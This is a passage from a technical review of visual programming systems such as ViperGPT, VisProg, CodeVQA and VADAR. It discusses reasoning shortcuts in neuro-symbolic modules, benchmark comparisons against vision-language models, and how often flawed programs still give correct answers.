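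In the paper's main example, a car has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still gives the correct answer every time. But if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

A program that counts black cats can go wrong in the same way. Suppose `find[cat]` and `filter[black]` are both learned modules. Each accepts or rejects every region of a photograph, and the program counts the regions that both accept.

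| Region shows | Intended `find` | Intended `filter` | Shortcut `find` | Shortcut `filter` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a black cat | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| a ginger cat | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| a black dog | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| a ginger dog | reject | reject | reject | accept |

In the shortcut, `find` looks for black cats and `filter` accepts everything. This gives the right count for every possible photograph, so collecting more photographs for this question doesn't help. To get every count right, both modules must accept black cats, and for each of the other three kinds of animal, either `find` or `filter`, or both, must reject it. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to do this, only one of which is the intended way.

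Other questions narrow down the possibilities. "How many cats are there?" uses only `find[cat]`, so that module must accept ginger cats and reject dogs. Four of the 27 ways remain, and they differ only in what `filter` does with dogs. A question that applies `filter[black]` to every animal leaves only the intended one. This works only if `find[cat]` behaves the same way in each question. If its word vector also contains information about the word "black" in the first question, it can select black cats there and all cats in the second, so the shortcut still works. Subramanian and colleagues' remedy of isolating the words prevents this.

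The general formula for counting shortcuts follows the same steps. Let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts that the network reads in their place, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Then:

number of shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for all g in the training data) − 1

The formula subtracts 1 for the correct reading. It covers networks that always read the same concepts in the same way, and α ranges over every reading the network can learn. Shortcuts therefore become rarer if the rule is stricter, the training data covers more cases, the training also rewards correct concepts, or the network's design rules out some readings.

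Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the role of data with a network that learns to add handwritten digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it still gets both sums right. Ten readings fit the first sum and six fit the second, so 60 combinations fit both. Adding the examples 4 + 4 = 8 and 2 + 2 = 4 would leave only the correct one.

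That solution depends on the network reading each digit separately. The same overview shows how much this matters, using a network that must report whether two bits differ. If the network reads both bits together, there are 15 shortcuts even when the training data includes every combination. Applying one function to each bit in turn leaves one shortcut, which swaps 0 and 1 throughout. More training on this question can't remove it, because swapping both bits never changes whether they differ.

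When the count is zero, a theorem guarantees that any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts. The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. It also assumes that the reasoning step never gives an answer full probability while the network's probability is split between concepts that lead to different answers. The proof requires unlimited data, so it describes an ideal case.

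A second theorem in the overview is less encouraging. If some answers follow from more than one combination of concepts, and the network is flexible enough to learn any reading, then it can have no error on the answers while its error on the concepts grows without limit. In NLVR2, the only answers are true and false, and an enormous number of combinations lead to each, so high accuracy there implies very little about the modules.

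In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues also tested how often networks actually learn shortcuts. They trained three kinds of system to add digits, using every possible pair. Between 83% and 100% of the networks that fitted the data well had learned shortcuts. When the design made each network read the digits separately, none had. But this design did not prevent shortcuts when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs. One system then scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

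They found a milder version of this problem in real driving scenes, where a system had to choose actions using 21 concepts. When trained only on the actions, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. When also trained on concept labels, it scored 68.2 on actions and 60.5 on concepts. The result on NLVR2 was similar, with much better intermediate results but a loss of a few points of accuracy.

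For small problems, a computer can look for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes an exhaustive search that lists the shortcuts a set of rules allows, and a procedure that adds rules until no shortcuts are left. This seems hard to do for questions about ordinary photographs, because nobody can write down all the concepts in advance.

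### Do separately trained modules solve the problem?

Surís and colleagues cite the 2020 findings to argue against joint training. ViperGPT's vision models are never updated in response to a program's answer, so training cannot shift work between `find` and `verify_property`. Programs usually count with Python's `len`, which receives a list, not the image. ViperGPT also needs no special remedy to isolate words, because `find("cat")` passes the detector only the string "cat".

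This is a good answer to leakage, but module-wise faithfulness also requires the outputs to be right, which separate training doesn't ensure. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* bases its finding about VisProg's vision models on manually inspecting 100 examples from each of three benchmarks: GQA, NLVR2 and a set of questions about photographs from the Open Images collection. Very few errors came from the programs. When asked what a large door was made of, the question-answering model gave "glass" a probability of 0.318 and "wood" 0.317, so the program returned "glass", which was wrong. A trace that keeps only the top answer would not show that the two were nearly tied.

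*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) breaks down errors more exactly for newer models, on questions about graphs (diagrams of points joined by lines). Unlike in ViperGPT, a single model reads the diagram, lists its connections in the code and adds an algorithm to compute the answer. Comparing the list with the true graph separates misreadings from bad algorithms. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a low reasoning setting, wrote 190 programs, of which 86 gave wrong answers. Of the 60 wrong programs that could be classified, 54 ran a sound algorithm on a misread diagram and 6 got both parts wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash's errors were more evenly split, with 11 misreadings, 10 bad algorithms and 7 cases of both.

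The same data shows how often right answers came with wrong intermediate values. Only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 104 correct programs contained a list that disagreed with the diagram, as did 6 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 405. These numbers could be too low, since some programs contain no list to compare. Still, the results differ sharply from those for Layer-count, which could count correctly even when given meaningless boxes. An exact algorithm can't look at the picture again to make up for a misread diagram.

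Checking module outputs on ordinary photographs is harder, because there is usually no record of what each module should have returned. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) instead compares a module's output with the outputs of other models. Its example of a module error is a model recognising a Labrador only as a "dog". The comparison can catch a mistake that only one model makes, but unlike a check against hand-drawn boxes such as those of Subramanian and colleagues, it will miss mistakes the models share.

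Training the modules separately also doesn't determine how much work a program gives to a single call. If Codex counts black cats with `find("black cat")`, it combines finding cats with checking their colour, the same two steps that ran together in the 2020 networks. Here the combination is at least visible, since the argument includes both the animal and the colour, and the module is faithful if it returns the black cats. But the trace no longer contains the cats that failed the colour test. If the call returns a tabby, a reader can't tell whether the detector got its colour wrong or didn't use the word "black" at all.

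Joint training has meanwhile come back. The 2025 work on VisProg, besides inspecting errors, introduces a method called EVPG that tunes the vision models using nothing but the final answers. VisProg normally keeps only the detector's top-ranked box, which blocks the usual way of passing corrections back through a network. EVPG considers all the candidate boxes and weights each by its probability:

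P(answer) = Σₖ P(answer | crop k) × P(crop k)

Training on the answers can then update both the question-answering model and the detector. With BLIP as the question-answering model, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2. The paper argues that the explicit program preserves interpretability. But EVPG supervises only the answers, the condition under which reasoning shortcuts arise.

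Some evidence suggests that the tuned modules learned real skills. After tuning on GQA alone, VisProg with a newer question-answering model improved by 4.1 points on the Open Images questions, while ordinary end-to-end tuning of the same model gained 1.7 points. Shortcuts tend to fail on new tasks, so this transfer counts in EVPG's favour.

Another of its experiments is harder to interpret that way. When half of the training programs had random arguments or the wrong modules, accuracy on NLVR2 still rose four points, to 77.8%. The paper presents this as robustness to noise, and the system may well have learned from the intact half. Even so, accuracy can evidently improve when many of the training programs are wrong, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that the modules do what their names say. The manual inspection doesn't settle the matter because it traced only the sources of wrong answers,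 and would have missed a module that returned the wrong box when the final answer was right.

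## Do programs improve answers on compositional benchmarks, and is the program the cause?

Designers of program-writing systems have usually promised both a readable account of each answer and more right answers. Up to 2023, the scores mostly supported the second promise, with these systems generally beating comparable models that wrote no programs by a few percentage points. But ViperGPT, unlike BLIP-2, also has an object detector, a second language model and a prompt full of worked examples, and any of these could raise its score. The cause also matters for whether the programs explain the answers. If a system does just as well when one VLM answers the whole question by itself, the steps in its programs may account for little of how it reached its answers.

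### The scores up to 2023

By 2019, models built for CLEVR, the benchmark of rendered cubes and spheres, had reported accuracies of 97% to 99%, including the first program-based models. *CLOSURE* (2019) tested whether such models could answer any question made from the same kinds of phrase. CLEVR questions sometimes identify an object by a property it shares with another, as in "the same size as the gray cylinder". *CLOSURE* put such phrases into types of question where CLEVR doesn't use them. Accuracy fell, although the models had been trained on every kind of phrase. The CLEVR scores therefore showed that the models could handle CLEVR's own combinations, but not that they could recombine the steps freely.

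The systems that prompted a language model to write programs started from much lower scores, because they worked on real photographs and did not train on the benchmarks. The table compares their main results with those of a comparable model that writes no programs and those of the best model in the same paper that did train for the benchmark. OK-VQA questions need outside knowledge, and COVR questions are about sets of up to five photographs.

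| System | Benchmark | Score | No programs | Trained for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg (2022) | GQA, a sample | 50.5 | 47.8 (ViLT) | – |
| VisProg | NLVR2 | 62.4 | – | 76.3 |
| ViperGPT (2023) | GQA | 48.1 | 44.7 (BLIP-2) | 72.1 |
| ViperGPT | RefCOCO | 72.0 | 55.0 (GLIP) | 94.0 |
| ViperGPT | RefCOCO+ | 67.0 | 52.2 (GLIP) | 91.7 |
| ViperGPT | OK-VQA | 51.9 | 45.9 (BLIP-2) | 58.8 |
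| CodeVQA (2023) | GQA | 49.0 | 46.6 | 65.1 |
| CodeVQA | COVR | 50.7 | 45.8 | 57.9 |
| CodeVQA | NLVR2 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 83.1 |

Trained models won every comparison in the last column. ViperGPT did beat them on part of NExT-QA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos. It scored 56.4 on the hard questions about causes, while the best trained model scored 47.8. But in the examples Surís and colleagues print, the program ends by giving GPT-3 a few captions and letting it pick an answer.

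ViperGPT's widest margin in the table is on RefCOCO, where it beat GLIP, its own detector, by 17 points. Programs plausibly help here, since a phrase like "the second man from the left" calls for sorting boxes by position, which Python does reliably. But RefCOCO+ has no location words, and the margin over GLIP is still 15 points there. Much of that margin probably comes from X-VLM, which ViperGPT can use to compare each candidate with the description. The lead also depends on the prompt. Without examples written for RefCOCO, Stanic and colleagues got 46.7, which is below GLIP's 55.0.

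The size of VisProg's lead on GQA depends on how much work goes into the prompt. VisProg beat ViLT, the network it uses to answer questions, by 2.7 points when Gupta and Kembhavi ran it five times with different sets of examples in the prompt and took the most common answer to each question. A single run with randomly chosen examples led by 0.4 points. A single run with 20 hand-picked examples, including four invented to cover failures seen during development, led by 2.2 points. Better examples presumably help by producing better programs, so this dependence doesn't make the programs useless.

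### What CodeVQA's programs add

Subramanian and colleagues complain that the papers on VisProg and ViperGPT "conflate the benefit of program synthesis" with the benefits of the language model, the examples and the vision models. To separate them, they compared CodeVQA with a baseline that skips the program and sends every question straight to the function CodeVQA's programs use for questions about an image. The baseline uses the same language model, captioning procedure and method of picking examples. CodeVQA's programs can also locate an object and choose the right photograph from a set, which the baseline can't, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the program and those two functions.

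The programs added 2.4 points on GQA, 4.9 on COVR and 0.6 on NLVR2. On COVR's validation questions, nearly all of the gain came from sets of four or five photographs:

| Photographs | Questions | Baseline | CodeVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 915 | 51.5 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 828 | 48.3 | 48.7 |
| 4 | 696 | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 4,440 | 46.9 | 53.4 |

One COVR question is whether the train next to a platform and the train near the snow are the same colour. CodeVQA's program picks the photograph that fits each description, queries the colour of the train in each, and compares the two words. It correctly returns "no". The baseline's captions contain the necessary information, but its language model has to process the captions for both photographs at once and answers "yes".

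On GQA, CodeVQA improved on the baseline most, by roughly 30%, for questions about whether something is to the left or right, or at the top or bottom. The program finds the coordinates of each object and compares them. CodeVQA also did better on questions joined by "and", but the baseline caught up on those when Subramanian and colleagues used a different language model, text-davinci-003, to answer the questions. So a better language model can sometimes answer such questions without decomposing them.

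The gain also depended on which examples Codex received. On 2,000 GQA validation questions, CodeVQA led the baseline by 3.2 points when both used examples similar to the question, and by 1.2 points when both used random ones. Adding more functions didn't always improve on the baseline. CodeVQA's results are still the cleanest evidence from 2023 that programs can raise accuracy, and they suggest that programs help with questions that require comparing positions or combining information from several photographs.

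### ViperGPT with the same functions for every task

The ViperGPT paper does not include a matched baseline. Surís and colleagues gave Codex a different set of functions for each benchmark, but BLIP-2 was not tailored in this way. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore reran both systems, with the full image API in ViperGPT's prompt for every benchmark.

| | BLIP-2, rerun | ViperGPT, as published | ViperGPT, one API for all |
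|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 41.9 | 48.1 | 44.0 |
| OK-VQA | 40.8 | 51.9 | 37.2 |
| Average gain over BLIP-2 | – | +8.7 | −0.8 |

Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that ViperGPT's advantage came from choosing functions to suit the task. The starting gain of +8.7 is partly due to their rerun of BLIP-2 with ViperGPT's settings, which scored a few points below the 44.7 and 45.9 that BLIP-2's developers reported. The advantage disappears with either set of BLIP-2 scores; with the developers' scores, the average gain falls from +4.7 to −4.7.

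The choice of functions may not explain the whole drop. Surís and colleagues had released only the full prompt, so Khandelwal and colleagues couldn't run the tailored version themselves. The published and one-API columns come from different runs of somewhat different code, which could account for some of the nine points.

Choosing functions to suit a task is legitimate, and anyone deploying such a system would do it, but it is also part of solving the problem. A person who knows that OK-VQA questions need facts and chooses functions to match has already settled the outline of most programs. The extra accuracy is then partly due to that person, and a user who reads the program won't see which functions were left out.

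### With only BLIP-2, and without it

Khandelwal and colleagues next tested how much ViperGPT's performance depends on BLIP-2. In one variant, they deleted every function except `simple_query`, which calls BLIP-2, and rewrote the examples in the prompt to match. In another, they deleted only `simple_query`. They used four benchmarks where the system has to produce its own answer: GQA, OK-VQA, A-OKVQA and VQAv2. VQAv2 is a long-established set of mostly simple questions about photographs.

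ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance with only the BLIP-2 module and 84% without it. The second result surprised Khandelwal and colleagues because no other module turns an image into text. They take it as a sign of robustness, since the program can use other modules to make up for a missing one.

The 84% depends on how they scored the answers. The benchmarks' own metrics compare the words of an answer with the answers that people gave, so "riding a horse" counts as wrong if the annotators wrote "horseback riding". Khandelwal and colleagues preferred to have a language model, InstructGPT, judge whether each answer was correct in light of the annotators' answers. They printed both sets of scores:

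| | ViperGPT, own metric | Without BLIP-2, own metric | ViperGPT, judge | Without BLIP-2, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 62.1 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 55.0 |
| GQA | 44.0 | 31.8 | 52.6 | 46.9 |
| OK-VQA | 37.2 | 7.7 | 57.1 | 49.6 |
| A-OKVQA | 39.5 | 4.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| Average | 45.7 | 22.4 | 58.8 | 49.1 |

Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT keeps only about 49% of its average score on the benchmarks' own metrics. On OK-VQA, removing BLIP-2 lowers the score from 37.2 to 7.7 under the benchmark's metric, but only from 57.1 to 49.6 under the judge's scoring.

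Both sets of scores may be unreliable. Without BLIP-2, programs for knowledge questions probably get more of their answers from InstructGPT, which tends to write whole phrases where the annotators wrote a word or two. A metric that matches words would then reject many good answers. Khandelwal and colleagues checked the judge on samples of 50 questions and found that it was right in 93% of the cases where it disagreed with the older metric. But those samples came from BLIP-2, the full ViperGPT and Successive Prompting, not from the variant without BLIP-2, where the two metrics differ most. The judge was also text-davinci-003, the same version of InstructGPT that ViperGPT uses as a module, so it may have been grading many of its own answers. The true share probably lies between 49% and 84%, and the lower half of that range would hardly count as robust.

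The result for the variant with only BLIP-2 is much less sensitive to the metric, keeping 95% of the average with the judge and 97% without. The 95% figure uses the better of two prompts for each benchmark, one with three training examples from that benchmark and one without. Using the same kind of prompt for every benchmark gives 91% or 92%. The examples helped slightly on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA but lowered the A-OKVQA score from 57.8 to 47.2, so even examples from the benchmark being tested can make the programs worse.

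BLIP-2 without a program does about as well as ViperGPT on average. It scores 59.7 to ViperGPT's 58.8 when graded by the judge, and 43.8 to ViperGPT's 45.7 on the benchmarks' own metrics.

On multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, ViperGPT got 52.9% right and BLIP-2 only 26.2%. BLIP-2 chose the option to which it gave the highest probability, while InstructGPT matched the output of ViperGPT's program to the nearest option. InstructGPT's matching could explain much of the difference. The ViperGPT variant with only BLIP-2, which also had InstructGPT's help, got 58.9% right. It also beat the full ViperGPT on ScienceQA, by 47.7% to 36.0%.

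### Programs against plain language

If most of the visual work happens in BLIP-2, a program may not be the best way to put questions to it. Khandelwal and colleagues compared the variant of ViperGPT that has only BLIP-2 with Successive Prompting, in which InstructGPT questions BLIP-2 step by step in plain English. These are the judge's scores, followed by accuracy for the two multiple-choice sets:

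| Benchmark | ViperGPT, only BLIP-2 | Successive Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 64.4 | 57.8 |
| GQA | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| OK-VQA | 53.8 | 45.1 |
| A-OKVQA | 57.8 | 55.2 |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 47.7 | 64.6 |

Breaking questions up in plain language achieved about 92% of the program variant's performance on open-ended questions and did better on multiple-choice questions. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need programs to benefit from breaking a question up.

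They note that programs with only BLIP-2 often make a single call, so much of the table compares asking BLIP-2 several questions with asking it one. On open answers, asking several questions was no better on GQA and worse on the other three datasets. The 17-point gain on ScienceQA may also have little to do with the choice between English and Python, because those questions need scientific knowledge. InstructGPT could use its own knowledge when it wrote the final answer, whereas the programs no longer had the function for asking a language model.

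Khandelwal and colleagues found no clear pattern in which types of question suit each method. The two methods score almost the same on GQA, but code is the better explanation if the program has more than one step.

### An exact program around an opaque call

A direct-query program runs exactly as written, but all the visual reasoning happens inside BLIP-2. If BLIP-2 alone scores as well as ViperGPT, a high ViperGPT score is not evidence of any reasoning beyond BLIP-2's.

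Equal average accuracy doesn't prove that the longer programs contribute nothing, because two systems can get the same number of questions right in different ways. ViperGPT without BLIP-2 still answered many questions correctly. To find out how often the program itself determines the answer, we have to count how often it relies on a VLM call about the whole image. Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this on GQA in *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API*, which compares VisProg with VADAR, their own program-writing system. VisProg relied on such a call for 34% of questions and VADAR for 24%.

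So most of the programs did more than that. But Marsili and colleagues observed that ViperGPT and VisProg tend to resort to direct queries when a question is complex, which is when a reader would most want to see the steps. ViperGPT's programs also often left out part of a complex question.

### Against newer vision-language models

BLIP-2 was a weak baseline by the standards of 2025. Marsili and colleagues compared program-writing systems with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and several other models of that generation. They say GQA's questions mostly take a single step, so they collected 500 harder ones about distances and sizes in real photographs for a benchmark called Omni3D-Bench. One example is how many bottles one would have to stack to reach the height of an armchair.

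Unlike ViperGPT, VADAR writes its own API. GPT-4o first reads 15 questions, without their answers, and proposes functions that might help with questions of that kind, such as one that decides whether one object is behind another. It writes the code for each function, and a Python interpreter checks that the code runs. GPT-4o then writes a program for each question. Writing the API first, instead of writing programs directly, raised accuracy on 100 CLEVR questions from 60.7% to 66.7%.

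| | CLEVR | Omni3D-Bench | GQA, a subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 26.2 | 26.7 | 42.0 |
| VisProg | 31.2 | 13.5 | 46.9 |
| VADAR | 53.6 | 40.4 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o, no programs | 58.4 | 42.9 | 54.9 |

VADAR does far better than the older systems on 3D questions, although ViperGPT used GPT-3.5 to write its programs, which worked better for it than GPT-4o. None of the three systems beats GPT-4o on its own. The gap on Omni3D-Bench is small enough to be partly noise, since the supplement to *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs for VADAR's scores there. The gap on GQA is harder to dismiss, because VADAR scores almost nine points lower than GPT-4o even though it uses GPT-4o both to write the programs and to answer questions about colour and material. Programs that used BLIP-2 had at least matched BLIP-2 on its own.

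VADAR's successors narrowed the gap. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) criticises VADAR for guessing from the text of the questions alone which functions will be useful. Its own method first solves problems with basic tools, then turns recurring patterns in the solutions into new functions. *pySpatial* (2026) uses programs that reconstruct the scene in 3D and can render it from a new viewpoint. It scored about 44 on Omni3D-Bench, 3.8 points above VADAR and just ahead of GPT-4o.

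*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) introduces VALOR, which trains a much smaller language model to write the programs. On 100 questions held out from Omni3D-Bench, VALOR scored 44.0 and VADAR 38.9. On the GQA subset from the VADAR experiment, VALOR scored 63.0, compared with 54.9 for GPT-4o. But VALOR also trains the model that locates objects, so better vision could account for part of these gains.

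By 2026 the VLMs had improved as well. In *SpatialClaw*, Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) ran the fairest comparison so far, because one VLM, Gemma 4 31B, did the reasoning in every condition. They tested it on 20 spatial benchmarks, first without tools and then with the same tools used in three ways. In the first, the model wrote one complete program, as in ViperGPT. In the second, it called named tools one at a time. In the third (SpatialClaw), it wrote code in steps and saw each step's results before writing the next. They also reran VADAR and pySpatial with Gemma writing the programs. The table gives the averages and the results for four of the benchmarks. MindCube's questions are about a scene shown from a few viewpoints, DSI-Bench's are about videos, and BLINK is a more general test.

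| | Average of 20 | Omni3D-Bench | MindCube | DSI-Bench | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53.4 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 45.3 | 75.7 |
| One complete program | 55.2 | 48.2 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 73.9 |
| Named tools | 56.7 | 55.7 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 73.9 |
| Code in steps | 59.9 | 54.3 | 72.8 | 62.9 | 73.4 |
| pySpatial | 47.8 | 50.6 | 67.1 | 43.7 | 60.3 |
| VADAR | – | 44.6 | – | – | – |

Writing a complete program in advance added 1.8 points on average. It did better than the model alone on 11 benchmarks, the same on two and worse on seven, including Omni3D-Bench, which Marsili and colleagues had designed to show what programs can do. Writing code in steps added 6.5 points. In Cho and colleagues' table, at least one of the other two ways of using tools did better than writing code in steps on Omni3D-Bench, BLINK and two of the video benchmarks, although they write that stepwise code beat both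 on every benchmark.

The published systems did worse than the bare model. pySpatial beat it on only four of the 20 benchmarks, and VADAR, which can't handle videos or several images, did worse on all four it could attempt. Cho and colleagues suggest that these systems may suit narrower tasks. VADAR's prompts were also developed with GPT-4o and may work less well with a different model.

One-pass programs are now one of several approaches. *DeSpatial* (2026) lists them alongside interactive exploration of a reconstructed scene, geometric constraints and libraries of reusable skills. *S-Agent 2.0* (2026) gives spatial questions to a general coding agent.

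### Where explicit computation still helps

The evidence that programs improve counting is mixed. On CLEVR's numerical questions, VADAR got 53.3% right and GPT-4o 52.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On Omni3D-Bench's counting questions, VADAR scored 21.7% and GPT-4o 28.1%. A program can count a list exactly with `len`, but its answer can still be wrong if the list contains the wrong boxes.

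Measuring gives a program more to do. Suppose a question says that a chair is 6 metres tall and asks for the height of a table in the same photograph. An object's true height is roughly proportional to its height in pixels multiplied by its distance from the camera:

table height = 6 × (table pixels × table depth) / (chair pixels × chair depth)

If the chair is 300 pixels tall at a depth of 2 metres and the table is 150 pixels tall at 3 metres, the answer is 6 × (150 × 3) / (300 × 2) = 4.5 metres. A VLM without tools would have to estimate the sizes, depths and result within one network, while a program does the arithmetic exactly and shows it. But if the depth estimator places the table at 4 metres, the same correct program returns 6 metres.

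Omni3D-Bench gives partial credit for such answers. It uses ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and the score is the share of them that exceed the relative error:

score = (number of tolerances t with |answer − truth| / truth < t) / 10

An answer of 6 metres is 33% too high, which is within the four widest tolerances, so it scores 0.4. VADAR and GPT-4o tied at 35.5 out of 100 on these measuring questions.

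Marsili and colleagues also tested whether the programs would be correct if the vision models made no errors. For CLEVR, they replaced the vision models with the known contents of each scene, and for 50 questions from Omni3D-Bench, they checked the programs by hand.

| | CLEVR, actual vision | CLEVR, perfect vision | Omni3D-Bench sample, perfect vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 26.2 | 42.6 | 54.9 |
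| VisProg | 31.2 | 39.9 | 66.0 |
| VADAR | 53.6 | 83.0 | 94.4 |

With perfect vision, VADAR's programs would have answered 83.0% of the CLEVR questions correctly. Marsili and colleagues point out that this is far above the best VLM's score, but the VLMs had to interpret the images themselves, so the figure is an upper limit for VADAR and doesn't show that it outperforms them. The result supports their suggestion that better detectors and depth estimators are a promising way to improve such systems. ViperGPT and VisProg had a different problem, since they got more than half of the CLEVR questions wrong even with perfect vision.

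Programs help most consistently on questions that combine several images or viewpoints. CodeVQA's advantage on COVR grew with the number of photographs. In the Gemma experiment, pySpatial trailed the bare model on most benchmarks but beat it by almost ten points on MindCube. Writing code in steps beat the other two ways of using tools by the most, 6 to 9 points, on camera motion, changes of viewpoint and relative direction. These tasks require tracking positions across images, and a program can store those positions as numbers.

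Running code accounts for less of the gain than the vision models the code calls. Cho and colleagues tested a smaller version of Gemma on 15 of the benchmarks with different sets of tools. It scored 48.7 with no tools, 51.4 when it could write and run code but could not call segmentation or 3D reconstruction models, and 56.9 with all the tools. Running code therefore added 2.7 points, and the vision models added another 5.5, about two thirds of the improvement.

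## How often does a wrong program give the right answer?

Some programs that are scored as correct on a benchmark have steps that don't answer the question but happen to return the right word. Such a program is still a faithful explanation, but a reader who takes it as evidence of sound reasoning will expect it to work on other photographs, where it may fail.

### Wrong programs and wrong module outputs

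A program is wrong if its logic doesn't match the question, so that it would fail on some photographs even with perfect modules. A correct program can still fail if a module returns a wrong output. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (Khan, BG and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of each. The wrong program checks whether a tag is red and then compares the tag's category with the word "bed", which has nothing to do with the question. The correct program relies on `find` to return an empty list if there is no squirrel, but the detector mistakes a dog for one.

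*ImageEye* (2023), which describes a system that writes programs for editing batches of photographs, measures whether a program is correct separately from whether it produces the right edit. A program counts as correct if it is equivalent to one that the researchers wrote by hand. They ran the generated programs on 60 sampled images and got the intended edit on 87% of them. Many of the failures were a single module error repeated across images, such as a face-recognition model failing to detect that one wedding guest was smiling.

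Estimates of how many errors come from the program vary widely. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, attribute 58% of errors to program logic in a preliminary evaluation. For VisProg, Gupta and Kembhavi found that incorrect programs were the leading source of errors on GQA, affecting 16% of the samples they inspected. The later paper on EVPG instead traced most of VisProg's errors to its vision models. All three studies looked for the causes of errors, so none counted wrong programs that gave right answers.

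Here is an invented program for the question "Is there a dog under the table?"

```
def execute_command(image):
    image_patch = ImagePatch(image)
    dog_patches = image_patch.find("dog")
    return "yes" if len(dog_patches) > 0 else "no"
```

The code has no line about a table. Even so, with a perfect detector it fails on only one kind of photograph:

| Photograph | Right answer | Program's answer |
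|---|---|---|
| A dog under the table | yes | yes |
| No dog | no | no |
| A dog, but not under the table | no | yes |

### How much luck can contribute

Suppose a generator writes programs for 1,000 yes/no questions and half of the programs are correct. Correct programs give the right answer 90% of the time, because modules sometimes fail, and wrong programs give it 50% of the time. These numbers are invented. The correct programs then produce 450 right answers and the wrong ones 250, so 250 of the 700 right answers, or 36%, come from wrong programs. In general,

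share of right answers from wrong programs = (1 − c)w / (cr + (1 − c)w)

where c is the share of programs that are correct, r is how often a correct program gives the right answer, and w is how often a wrong one does.

Better modules barely change the share of right answers that come from wrong programs. If correct programs were right every time, the share would still be 33%. The kind of question matters much more. On open-ended questions such as "What is the man holding?", a wrong program rarely gives the right word. If it does so 5% of the time, wrong programs account for 25 of 475 right answers, or about 5%. Questions about colour fall in between, because a few colours are very common. With w at 20%, the share is 18%.

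Accuracy would be 70% on the yes/no questions and 47.5% on the open-ended ones, even though the programs are equally good. A right answer to a yes/no question is weaker evidence that the program's logic is correct.

### What people found when they read the programs

Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how often programs that give the right answer are wrong in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, the first version of the ViUniT paper. They took 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly, all written by the small open model CodeLlama-7B. Two annotators with at least three years of Python experience graded the programs as correct (0), partially correct (1), incorrect (2) or irrelevant to the question (3).

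According to the abstract, 33% of the programs were incorrect. The introduction says that "only 33%" were correct, but this looks like a slip. The same sentence says that 70% of the incorrect programs, or 23% of the total, would need significant rewriting, which fits if 33% of the programs were incorrect, not 67%.

In its more detailed evaluation, *ViUniT* rates 77% of the programs "fully correct", which seems to conflict with both numbers. Its supplement shows that this category includes every program with an average grade of 1 or lower, including those with "some issues". The other 23% match the share that needed significant rewriting. The figures are consistent if about 10% of the programs had minor flaws and 23% had serious ones. Only 14% had an average grade of 2 or worse.

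So between about one in seven and one in three right answers came from a flawed program, depending on how serious a flaw has to be to count. The annotators often disagreed about the exact grade. Their kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.24 on the four grades and 0.59 when the grades were merged into two. The sample was also small, and the programs came from a 7-billion-parameter model that was weak even in 2024, so these rates may not hold for newer generators.

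CodeLlama-7B answered 36.0% of the GQA questions correctly, counting crashes as failures. If a third of those correct answers came from flawed programs, the model produced both a correct answer and a sound program for about 24% of the questions.

### Tests that look only at the answer

Programmers write tests to catch bad logic, and PropTest does the same for generated programs. Its tests check the answer's data type, form and meaning. Koo and colleagues report that PropTest scores 46.1% on GQA, 6.0 points higher than ViperGPT with the same language model, Llama 3 8B.

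Little of this gain comes from catching bad answers. Koo and colleagues also put the tests in the prompt for generating the program, where they indicate what the answer should look like. With the tests in the prompt but never run, PropTest scored 45.8%, so running them added only 0.3 points. Including them in the prompt probably also explains why the programs crashed less. Runtime errors on GQA fell from 322 to 227 and syntax errors from 89 to 36.

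For the dog question, such a test would check that the answer is "yes" or "no", so the invented program passes on every photograph. The tests also can't detect a program that compares positions the wrong way round, or one that reports the colour of the wrong car, because the result still has the right type and form. Koo and colleagues found that many wrong results passed on GQA, giving yes/no questions as an example.

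The tests can check more when the task is to locate something. For "the player facing right with hand up", they check whether the returned box contains a player, whether the player faces right, and whether a hand is up. This would expose a program that left out the raised hand. But for "the second person from the right", a test that only checks whether the box contains a person would pass even if it was the wrong person.

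Even a perfect test of the answer can't expose a wrong program that got the answer right, because the test passes every right answer. When Koo and colleagues ran their GQA tests on the reference answers, 91.7% passed, and a right answer would pass just as easily if a wrong program had produced it by luck.

### Tests on other images

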